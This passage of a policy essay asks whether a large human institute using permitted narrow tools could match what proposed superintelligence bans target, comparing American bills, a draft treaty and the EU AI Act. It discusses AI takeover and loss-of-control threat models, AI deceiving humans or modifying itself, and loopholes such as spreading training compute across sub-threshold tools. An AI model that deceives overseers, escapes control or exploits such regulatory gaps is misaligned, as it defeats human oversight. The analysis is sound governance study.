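# Could people using many narrow tools reach the capabilities that a ban on AI is meant to prevent?

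## What exactly is the worry, and what is a ban on AI meant to prevent?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means an AI system far more capable than people across most cognitive tasks. Several groups want governments to ban its development. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that ASI can be developed safely and the public supports developing it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a possible treaty for such a ban, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national ban, co-sponsored by Representative Greg Casar (Washington Examiner, *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*,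 2026).

These people want to ban some AI development, not software in general. Scher and colleagues would stop large new training runs and some kinds of research, but let everyone keep using today's safer AI applications. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly assumes that society can keep narrow systems, such as those that play Go or recognise speech, while refusing to build general and superhuman ones.

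Suppose such a ban is in force and works. Narrow tools remain on sale. A narrow tool is legal software that does one kind of task and sets no goals of its own. People can buy as many of these tools as they like and hire as many colleagues as they can afford. The worry is that a large, well-organised group equipped in this way could do what the ban is meant to prevent without using any prohibited AI. Such a group is a collective, which means people together with their rules and tools, whose joint output an observer can judge as a whole. Firms, agencies, markets and open networks of volunteers are all collectives in this sense.

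### An institute of 5,000

Suppose an institute employs 5,000 specialists and owns five tools that the ban permits. A structure predictor computes a protein's folded shape from its sequence. A circuit simulator shows how an electronic design will behave before anyone builds it. A forecasting tool assigns probabilities to future events, a proof checker confirms that each step of a formal argument follows from the last, and a search engine finds documents. A thick book of rules specifies who does each part of a job, who checks it and where the result goes next.

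A client asks for an enzyme that breaks down a common plastic at room temperature. The intake office splits the request into about forty sub-tasks. Librarians collect what chemists already know. Biochemists propose variants and run them through the structure predictor, and a separate team ranks the results without knowing which variants the biochemists favour. The forecaster estimates each candidate's chance of passing a laboratory test. Engineers simulate the sensor board for the reactor, and mathematicians use the proof checker to verify that the control program can never overheat the vessel. Perhaps a dozen people see the whole job. The client chose the plastic as the target, which none of the tools could have done, and the same rule book would work for a client who wanted something harmful.

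### Four capabilities, and what it would take to match them

The people who draft bans describe their fears in different ways. Four capabilities matter most here, and the institute's position is different for each.

The gravest is the disempowerment of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as ASI if it can plan and carry out that disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". To match that, the institute would need a plan spanning finance, weapons, communications and politics, and would have to act on it faster than governments could respond. It would also have to keep its own staff obedient or unaware of the plan. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) thinks it nearly impossible to unite a large group of people completely behind one purpose, a problem that identical programs with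 a shared goal would not face. Speed is another obstacle. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee reacts at human speed, but the company did its own thinking about theft months earlier, when managers wrote the procedures.

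Weapons of mass destruction look easier for the institute to build. Scher and colleagues fear that malicious actors will use AI to develop new biological weapons and carry out wide-scale cyberattacks. The institute would have to produce a working design, get the materials and build the weapon without being discovered. None of these steps obviously requires more than human intelligence, and much of the work splits into the kind of sub-task that the rule book already handles. AI would change the danger partly by reducing the number of people required. If a system can replace a laboratory's worth of experts, a handful of people can attempt what used to take a full staff. The institute already has that staff, so it might match the capability while remaining expensive, conspicuous and rare, which is less dangerous than thousands of people having the same capability.

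The drafters pay much less attention to mass persuasion. Scher and colleagues mention propaganda in a single sentence, alongside mass surveillance and police-state oppression, as a route to extreme concentrations of power, and Sanders and Casar leave it out of their summary. If one message works for everybody, a collective needs only a few good writers and a broadcaster. But if persuasion takes a separate conversation with each person, the collective's size limits how fast it can work. If all 5,000 specialists dropped their other work and each held twenty conversations a day, they would manage 100,000 a day and need 500 days to talk once to every adult in a country with 50 million adults. Anyone running a chatbot can hold more conversations at once by starting more copies.

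The last concern is the rapid improvement of AI itself. Scher and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and, within months or a few years, produce AI far beyond human ability. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of that research range from 2028 to 2033. An institute without AI could imitate the loop by improving itself at a comparable pace, recruiting better people, buying better tools and rewriting its own rules. Alternatively, its staff could do the AI research themselves and build the forbidden system. The draft treaty already addresses this second possibility, at least on paper. It restricts research as well as computation and has inspectors rely on interviews and whistleblowers, so on this one item it covers groups of people as well as machines.

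### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Whether the institute could do any of this depends on what kind of intelligence a group can have. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguishes three forms.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A mind running ten thousand times faster than a human brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

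A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and its thinking is vastly better in quality. Bostrom writes that it would surpass people in this respect by at least as much as people surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

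The institute belongs, if anywhere, with the collective form of superintelligence. Bostrom lists a similar possible path to superintelligence, in which organisations link human minds with one another and with "various artifacts and bots". But he denies that any present organisation qualifies, because his definition requires a candidate to vastly outperform the firms, universities and states of the early twenty-first century, not just one clever person. He says that neither a better format for conferences nor a 50 per cent rise in world population would be enough. His example of what would be enough is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every ten billion births, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

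Bostrom accepts that, because the threshold moves, humanity today already comes close to a collective superintelligence compared with humanity in the Pleistocene, which had at most a thousandth as many people and no writing. The label therefore describes how far a group is ahead of its contemporaries, not the thing a ban is concerned with, which is what the group can do to them.

A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* objected to MegaEarth, claiming that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000 and concluding that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. The commenter did not publish the data in the thread, so the figure deserves little weight. The dispute still matters because if the returns to extra people fall that steeply, even MegaEarth might achieve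 less than expected.

Bostrom's account of what collectives do well and badly is more useful for judging the institute. Collectives excel at problems that people can break into parts, work on side by side and check independently. They struggle when the parts all depend on one another and nobody can verify a step until the whole is done. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*, and he suspects that some strategy and some scientific breakthroughs are also beyond such a group. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI safety, applies the point to companies. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but it cannot write an operating system in one minute however many people it hires. AISafety.info also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to find general relativity, though this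 is an untested intuition and would be hard to test.

This suggests, roughly, that weapons design can mostly be split into separate tasks, but a plan to disempower humanity may not be, because each move depends on how opponents responded to the last one. Bostrom guesses that better networks and organisations might become weakly superintelligent in the long run, but will more likely just help people solve problems a little faster. Anyone drafting a ban should also be concerned by his claim that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, and that ordinary human intelligence may be able to as well.

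### A yardstick that no existing organisation can pass

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reserves the term ASI for an AI system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve if it recruited from the whole human population, whether through one brilliant member or a team of the ideal size.

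On this definition, no organisation of people can be superintelligent, even if we ignore the word "artificial". For any task t, let H(t) be the best result that any human group could get. A superintelligence must score above H(t) on virtually every task. An organisation is itself a human group, so it can score at most H(t). The claim that no company is superintelligent therefore follows from the definition, not from any evidence about companies.

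But H(t) rises as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, people could meet any standard by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by comparing an ASI with groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably beat these groups, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. A group that owns a modern structure predictor, as the institute does, has more than 2010 technology, so the argument from the maximum does not cover it. Whether it could pass this test is an empirical question.

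If "tens of thousands" means 20,000, the comparison group spends 200,000 person-years on its problem, while the institute, which must finish in one year, has 5,000. Assuming output grows in proportion to effort, the institute's tools and rules would have to make each member about forty times as productive as an expert of 2010. A tool may well do that for one task, perhaps predicting the shape of a protein, but the definition requires it on virtually all tasks, and five narrow tools cannot come close to that.

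A group can fall far short of the DeepMind standard and still design a weapon, so failing this test is not very reassuring. Sanders and Casar set a much lower bar, under which a system counts if it matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. Five thousand specialists already do that, and the definition excludes them only because it applies to AI systems, which is a legal question for later. It makes more sense to compare such groups with AI one capability at a time.

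### Harm that someone directs and harm that nobody chose

The institute could do damage in two quite different ways, and people who discuss the subject often run them together.

The institute's director, or a government that has taken over its board, may decide to make a pathogen and use the rule book to divide the work so finely that most of the staff never learn what they are making. Only a few people intend the result, and they use the institute as a tool to produce it.

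The harm may also be unintended. Each department could meet its targets and each client could get what the contract promised, yet the combined result could be a disaster that no member wanted and perhaps none foresaw. Bostrom describes an organisation of this type that can run most businesses and invent most technologies, but neglects precautions against existential risks, grows explosively for a short while and collapses. He still counts it as a collective superintelligence if it is capable enough, because the term implies neither goodness nor wisdom.

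Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI, between people who misuse AI as a tool and AI systems that pursue goals that don't include human survival, and so may cause extinction as a side effect. They think humanity can probably survive the misuse, and that a halt to AI development is mainly a response to the danger of losing control. If they are right, a collective that helps a tyrant would recreate the lesser of the problems their treaty addresses. A group of people would recreate the greater one only if it escaped everyone's control, including that of its own members, and did something nobody could undo.

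The parallel is imperfect, and most of the differences favour the collective. The institute is made up of people who would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else, and they can notice what is happening, object, resign or call a newspaper. This offers less protection when a rule book divides the work into small pieces, because each person then sees less of the whole. The remedies also differ. Police can look for a conspirator, but if nobody chose the harm, somebody has to change the targets and the rules instead.

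### Earlier work on the question

Few writers have addressed the question directly. The closest work is probably *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which concerns biotechnology. It argues that people working with "savant" systems, which arrive before any superintelligence, may already make the risk of an existential catastrophe very high. A later superintelligence could then add little to that risk, since a probability cannot exceed one, so a sensible policy should deal with the human risk first. This reasoning holds only if the earlier risk is that high. The paper illustrates the argument with a hypothetical curve and concedes that the true shapes of both curves are unknown.

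In *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, AI Impacts asks whether any human organisation has the characteristics that lead some researchers to expect catastrophe from a superintelligence and, if some do, what has kept them from causing one. The page lists seven studies of group performance, most of which found that groups beat individuals on tasks such as puzzles, mazes and estimates of weight. These were mostly small groups doing short exercises, which is very different from 5,000 specialists working with a rule book. AI Impacts leaves its main question open.

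The rest of the discussion is scattered. In a forum thread, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, people argue over whether overhead limits systems as they grow. In *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, a talk listed by the Berkman Klein Center, Weyl argues that corporations and markets are already the real superintelligences. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view of the danger, treating better group thinking as a protection against catastrophe. None of these works starts from a ban on AI.

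## How do bans define AI, and would a group of people with tools fall under them?

The main proposals for a ban all define what they prohibit by combining a noun, such as "AI system" or "computational system", with a test of what the system can do or how much computation went into making it. The institute of 5,000 would meet several of the capability tests, but in nearly every case it would be legal because the noun doesn't cover it.

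### The American bill and its changing definition

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Senate bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither had become law by early October. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), published by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press rated the legislation's chances as poor because Republicans control Congress and lawmakers have struggled to agree even on milder rules.

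The sponsors changed their definition of ASI in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. In early September, Sanders and Casar defined it as AI that matches human cognitive performance, including any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". An AI that only equalled a competent person in most subjects would have met the first definition but not the second.

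An alternative test is whether a system could disempower humanity, and its wording also varies. The early summary covers systems able to "plan and execute" the disempowerment, and the Associated Press report also includes both planning and execution. The press release refers to "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity" and doesn't mention planning. Without the planning requirement, the test might cover a system that could do enormous damage but needed somebody else to supply the strategy.

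None of this changes much for the institute, since every version applies only to an AI. The sponsors' summaries do not explain what makes something an AI, so whether the institute is covered would depend on the statute's definition.

### What counts as an AI

Two other American proposals show how Congress might define AI. The Senate bill S. 2938, reproduced in ETO AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), defines AI as technology that "enables a device or software" to make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. It defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool" within the field. The institute is neither a device nor software. Its structure predictor and its forecaster are probably AI systems, but the definition applies to one program at a time and does not treat the five tools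 and the people who use them as a single system. This is a rule by component, meaning a ban that tests each system or part separately.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, has looser wording. One of its definitions covers an artificial system "developed in computer software, physical hardware, or other context" that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or communication. Congress had already used nearly the same words in the defence authorisation act it passed in 2018.

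A prosecutor could argue that "other context" includes a rule book and 5,000 employees. Lawyers have long called the corporation an artificial person, somebody designed the institute, and its work requires planning and communication. But when a list of specific things ends in a general phrase, courts usually take the phrase to cover more things of the same kind, and software and hardware are both machinery. They would also notice that people don't ordinarily call a research institute "artificial intelligence". If the definition appeared in a criminal statute, American courts would also tend to resolve serious doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour. The Standard reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people who recklessly breach parts of the Sanders and Casar bill. The institute would probably win, but it would have to argue a point that would never arise under S. 2938.

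The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines AI as "a computational system", and they admit that their definition may include spellcheck. The definition is very broad in the software it covers, but whether it also covers people depends on what "computational" means. Before electronic computers, "computer" was a job title, and offices of clerks produced mathematical tables by following written procedures of the same general type as the institute's rule book.

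Few regulators would accept that argument as it stands, but it becomes harder to dismiss as software does more of the institute's work. If programs replaced every specialist, the institute would certainly be a computational system. Suppose instead that the specialists stayed but approved 99 of every 100 outputs without reading them, while a script passed each result to the next tool. The institute would employ as many people as before, but software would do nearly all the work. The number of employees doesn't show whether they are exercising judgement, so a definition that excludes groups of people needs some other way to tell.

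The European Union's AI Act (2024), already in force, regulates AI but does not ban ASI. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that operates with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude several kinds of program, including basic data processing, classical heuristics (hand-written rules of thumb for searching through options) and very simple prediction, such as forecasting next week's sales from the past average.

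Under these guidelines, some of the institute's tools are AI systems and others probably are not. The structure predictor is an AI system because it learned from data and infers a shape from a sequence. So is the forecaster, unless it does little more than take averages. The search engine is also one if it learned how to rank documents. The proof checker applies fixed rules of logic and the circuit simulator solves known equations, so both are probably ordinary software. The institute itself is not machine-based. The guidelines allow that a biological or organic system can be machine-based if it provides computational capacity, but the Commission presumably meant computers made of living cells, not groups of people.

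### Counting operations

Drafters can avoid some of this argument by setting a numerical threshold. The number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single arithmetic steps, used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model may be. The Standard reports that the House bill generally defines an "advanced AI system" as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.

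Scher and colleagues would set the limits much lower. They would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by their figures, so their treaty would prohibit a new model trained with that much compute, although the American bill would not count it as advanced. They chose cautious limits because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

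The years of training that an institute's staff go through do not count towards these totals. The limits also apply to each tool separately, not to the sum of the institute's tools. An institute could therefore own 200 narrow tools that each took 9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. Their combined training compute would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the treaty's prohibited level, though none of them would even have needed approval.

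This gap is probably less serious than it appears from the total. Two hundred separately trained models do not combine what they have learned the way one large model can, and people have to carry results from each model to the next. How much is lost along the way depends on the group of people and cannot be determined by counting operations.

The limits can also apply to tools that are clearly narrow. ESM3, a protein-design model described by Hayes and colleagues in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025), took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A successor of the same size would be just over the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars, but they discuss these exceptions alongside their limits on research. An exception for an application might not also raise the limit on training.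 If it didn't, the ban would restrict the institute's best tool but not the institute itself.

The treaty's controls on hardware would affect the institute sooner. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $100 for each of the institute's 5,000 specialists. A serious user of structure prediction could easily need more than that, and would have to move its work to a site where inspectors check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. The inspectors would find the institute running software that the treaty allows, and would have no reason to ask what the specialists were doing with the results.

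A real collective might also be better equipped than this imaginary institute, because the treaty would let it keep using today's general-purpose chatbots, which the institute does not have. A group that combined thousands of specialists with these chatbots, the last legal generation, would be more capable, and its status under the treaty would be no clearer.

### Tests of what a system can do

The American bill also has a restriction that could matter more to the institute than the ban on ASI. The Standard describes it as a limit on systems that could help create ASI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

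As an organisation, the institute has all of these characteristics. Its chemists could help to design a weapon, its managers could lie to an inspector, and its board could rewrite its rules within a week. The definitions exclude the institute because it is not an AI system. However, its structure predictor is an AI system under most of the definitions above, and the same calculation can show how a useful enzyme or a toxin folds. Whether that counts as "uplift" depends on where the threshold for help is set. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so he presumably does not want to ban protein prediction. A future secretary who took a stricter view could still stop the institute from using the tool, while its biochemists could continue their work.

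The bill's sponsors also want to punish anyone who tries to "circumvent" its prohibitions. For companies, the punishment would be a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. Because the bill prohibits developing or deploying a certain kind of AI, a group that uses people to reach a similar result without ever building one is not circumventing it. The term better describes a company that hides a training run behind shell companies. Covering the institute would take a rule about purposes or results, which raises separate problems of cost.

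The draft treaty defines ASI as an AI able to plan and execute the destruction of humanity. The definition requires the system to be an AI but not to have broad knowledge. Without the word "AI", it might already cover a government with a large nuclear arsenal, if a nuclear war could kill everyone. Nobody reads the treaty as a ban on governments, and it would be strange to treat an institute differently merely because it relied on better software instead of nuclear weapons.

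The test in *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, suits the institute best. Aguirre is concerned with AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would apply lighter rules to systems with one or two of these properties and prohibit powerful systems with all three. He also proposes caps on computation, including a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, far above the figures in the American bill and the draft treaty.

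Each of the institute's tools looks harmless on this test. The structure predictor is highly capable in one subject, can't work in any other, and does nothing until someone gives it a sequence. The proof checker has very little autonomy. But the whole institute is autonomous enough to turn a one-line request into forty sub-tasks and finish them without further instruction. It is general, because it employs experts in many fields, and it is at least as intelligent as those experts. None of its software scores highly on all three properties, but the institute does, because its people supply the autonomy and generality that Aguirre wants to keep out of the machines.

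Aguirre could reply that the combination is dangerous in a machine because such a machine can replace people and escape their control, whereas an institute made of people does neither in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the test to AI, but it is weaker when the danger is misuse, because a pathogen does its victims the same harm if people coordinated the work.

### The institute under each definition

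The table applies each definition to the institute and to its tools separately. The rows for S. 2938, the Great American AI Act and the EU show only what counts as AI, not what is illegal.

| Definition | Institute as a whole | Its tools | Words that decide the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ASI | Not caught | Not caught | "AI" for the institute; "most domains" for the tools |
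| Same Act: precursor characteristics | Not caught | Unclear for the structure predictor | "AI systems"; "uplift" |
| Same Act: 10²⁵ operations | Not caught | Not caught, unless a tool reaches the figure | "trained" |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Not caught | Structure predictor and forecaster probably caught | "device or software"; "particular" |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Unclear, probably not caught | Several probably caught | "other context" |
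| Draft treaty: ASI | Unclear, probably not caught | Not caught | "computational" for the institute; "plan and execute" for the tools |
| Draft treaty: training limits | Not caught | Depends on the computation used for each | "training" |
| Aguirre's three-part test | Not caught, despite high scores on all three properties | Not caught | "AI" for the institute; "autonomy" for the tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Not caught | Structure predictor and forecaster caught; proof checker and simulator probably not | "machine-based"; "infers" |

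No definition clearly covers the institute. Two leave it unclear because they use vague nouns, but nothing suggests that their drafters were thinking about organisations.

### When familiar software stops being AI

A ban might have to last for decades, and the people enforcing it later may understand "AI" differently from its drafters. Researchers have long complained about the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works reliably and people get used to it.

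The institute's own tools fit the pattern, because their predecessors came from AI research. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica* and became one of the founding achievements of AI. Proof software now handles such theorems as a routine step. In 1977 Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman published a circuit-analysis program in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, but engineers who buy circuit simulators today think of them as engineering software. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a route-finding method, in 1968 while working on a mobile robot, but few drivers would say that they consult an AI when they ask for directions.

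Software that was once widely regarded as AI can fall outside a later legal definition of it. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, newspapers around the world treated the match as a contest between a man and an artificial intelligence. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission used a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by hand-written rules as an example of software outside the EU definition of AI. Deep Blue worked largely in that way.

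These are selected cases, and counterexamples are easy to find. Since chatbots became popular, companies have been eager to describe ordinary software as AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. The AI effect is therefore a tendency that fashion and money can reverse, so it is not a reliable way to predict what a particular word will mean in 2056.

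Some definitions depend more than others on what people regard as AI. S. 2938 covers tools "within the field of artificial intelligence", so a protein-prediction tool could fall outside the statute without a vote in Congress if the profession stopped regarding protein prediction as part of its field. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not depend on how people classify the tool.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train now would take 10²⁴ after about two years and 10²² after a little more than six. Its developer could then train it without asking for approval under the treaty. This is one reason the treaty would also restrict research. Progress may also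 come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

The institute was legal from the start, so narrowing the definition of AI would change only which tools it may own. The regulator could reclassify protein prediction as ordinary software, then forecasting, then perhaps programs that propose experiments, with a sensible reason each time. After several decades, the same 5,000 people could hold tools that would have alarmed the ban's original drafters, without the enforcer having recorded a violation.

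### When officials can change the terms

Enforcers can also widen a definition. The American bill would have the secretary of the new department annually adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. To keep up with a threefold annual fall in the computation required, the secretary would have to cut the threshold to about 4 × 10²² within five years. Many more models would then need scrutiny, including some narrow ones.

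The draft treaty is more flexible. Its thresholds can change after it takes effect, a Director-General can amend terms, and its limits on research may extend to other approaches to AI if those seem likely to produce ASI. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because they expect that an alternative to today's methods would need far less computation, so the original thresholds would miss it. They also keep the number of parties needed to modify the agreement small so that changes can be made quickly.

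Whether the treaty covers the institute's staff now depends on which kind of change an official makes. Lowering a threshold can take away the institute's tools or put them under supervision, but it cannot cover the staff, because even a limit of one operation would apply only to trained models. Changing the meaning of "computational system" could cover everyone. Suppose that ten years into the treaty, a group with no banned software designs a dangerous pathogen, and the Director-General responds by extending the term to any organised procedure in which people and programs jointly produce plans or designs. The institute would then become a computational system without any change to its staff, tools or clients. It would also become an ASI if anyone judged it capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction.

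Such an amendment would also cover many other organisations. Drug companies, engineering firms, universities and armies all use people and programs to produce plans, and the treaty's own technical staff would too. Governments would have strong reasons to resist the amendment, and the Director-General would probably need exceptions for almost every organisation it covered. A narrower extension after a specific incident is more likely, such as one covering groups that design pathogens. That would be easier to defend, but it would regulate a dangerous activity and have little to do with the definition of AI.

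The meaning of a term can also change without a formal amendment. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, President Trump said he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* noted that he seemed unaware that superintelligence already had a specific meaning. If federal agencies follow the instruction, their documents may use the term for a forecasting program. A statute that defines the term would not be affected, because courts apply the statute's definition. But a guideline or contract that banned "superintelligence" without defining it could cover the institute's forecasting program and still not cover the 5,000 people who read its forecasts.

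## Are corporations and bureaucracies already superhuman optimisers?

Lawmakers and treaty drafters exclude groups of people from their definitions of AI with almost no comment. Several writers think this is an important omission, because companies, and perhaps states and markets, already behave as people fear a superintelligence would. They regard a company as an optimiser, a process that reliably pushes the world towards states that rank high on some measure, whether or not anyone in the company has that measure as a goal. If they are right, a ban on ASI would leave existing superhuman optimisers in place.

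### Four versions of the claim

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a December 2017 talk, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) describes corporations as "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as people, and they replace employees much as a body replaces cells. He compares them with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything it can reach into them. Stross thinks Elon Musk, who fears such a machine, already runs several, including Tesla, which maximises batteries, and SpaceX, which maximises the payload it puts into orbit. A company that brings in no money goes bust or gets bought, so all companies end up pursuing revenue, whatever their founders intended. Stross didn't expect human-like AI any time soon. He wanted to use the history of companies to predict how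 newer technologies would behave and how badly regulators would keep up.

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), by another science-fiction writer, Ted Chiang, starts from Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. The AI can solve problems that no human could, but it doesn't evaluate whether its plan is a good idea. Chiang argues that corporations also lack this insight. Their managers are presumably capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that Silicon Valley's fear of AI is really a fear of its own form of capitalism, and he wants companies to change how they behave.

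Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022) that all three systems reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as pixels, prices or ticked boxes on a form, and then find patterns in those inputs without understanding what causes them. He compares this to Kepler, who worked out that planets move in ellipses but didn't know why until Newton later explained it. Danzig thinks markets and junior officials can only find patterns, as Kepler did, while senior officials can add some understanding of causes. He also thought machine learning could only find patterns, but he was writing in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and that part of his comparison has dated faster than the rest.

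The institute of 5,000 could easily have this problem. If its forms record an enzyme's yield, stability and cost but have no box for possible misuse, a department that sees only the form cannot notice the danger. Danzig wants to learn how to control machines, and he suggests supervising them as managers supervise junior officials, through probation, audits and removal. His classification doesn't show how capable a bureaucracy is, since he thinks intelligence is "in the eye of the beholder".

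In *Shoggoths amongst us*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) expands on an article he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They describe markets, bureaucracies and democracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information, and large language models as a newer, smaller system of the same kind. In their view the Singularity, the transformation of human life by such systems, began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. But Farrell denies that any of these systems is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf. He wants people to study how the old systems and the new one affect each other instead of worrying about a machine revolt.

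### The argument in steps

None of the four writers sets out the whole argument, though Stross comes close. A version that would matter for a ban goes like this:

1. A corporation has a goal that differs from human welfare.
2. It pursues that goal consistently, even when people object.
3. It is better than any individual at the work the goal requires.
4. Anything that meets the first three conditions is dangerous in the way that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be.
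5. So the danger that a ban on ASI is meant to prevent already exists, and would survive the ban.

Farrell would reject the first step. Stross accepts it, but he lists several goals for each company: its declared purpose, profit, expansion and whatever its current boss wants. An observer with four goals to choose from can explain almost anything a company has done. The claim is informative only if someone can name the goal beforehand and use it to predict how the company will respond when circumstances change. Revenue does fairly well on this test. If a new tax makes a product unprofitable, most companies will stop selling it, raise the price or lobby against the tax.

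### When a group has judgements of its own

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit give a stricter test in their book *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are and preferences about how they should be, and can act on the two together. A group can qualify if it has a procedure for forming judgements and sticking to them. These judgements can't always be just a tally of what the members think, as a small example shows.

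Suppose a client asks the institute to modify a virus for use in a vaccine. Three directors have to decide. They all agree that the institute should accept the contract if its laboratory is secure and the client is honest, and otherwise refuse.

| | The laboratory is secure | The client is honest | Accept the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
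| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Most directors believe the first condition holds, most believe the second holds, and most think the board should refuse, although everybody agreed to accept if both conditions held. This is called the discursive dilemma. If each director's views on the two conditions were coin tosses, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9 per cent.

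The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the conditions and letting those votes decide whether to accept the contract. It then accepts a contract that two of its three directors think it should refuse. Or it can vote only on the contract and refuse, but then no reason for refusing has majority support. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers to linked questions if it allows members any consistent set of views, gives every member equal weight and treats every question in the same way.

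Groups that want to be consistent therefore have to let some decisions settle others, and their judgement on a question can differ from what most of their members think. List and Pettit conclude that such groups are agents in their own right. This gives some support to the first step. It is also a little alarming for the institute, whose rule book could commit it to dangerous work that most of its directors oppose, but the directors can see the result and reopen the question. Passing the test is also very weak evidence of ability, since a well-run parish council could do it. A market probably fails because traders never adopt a common set of judgements, so the systems Danzig groups together don't all have the same claim to be agents.

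### How consistently do companies pursue their goals?

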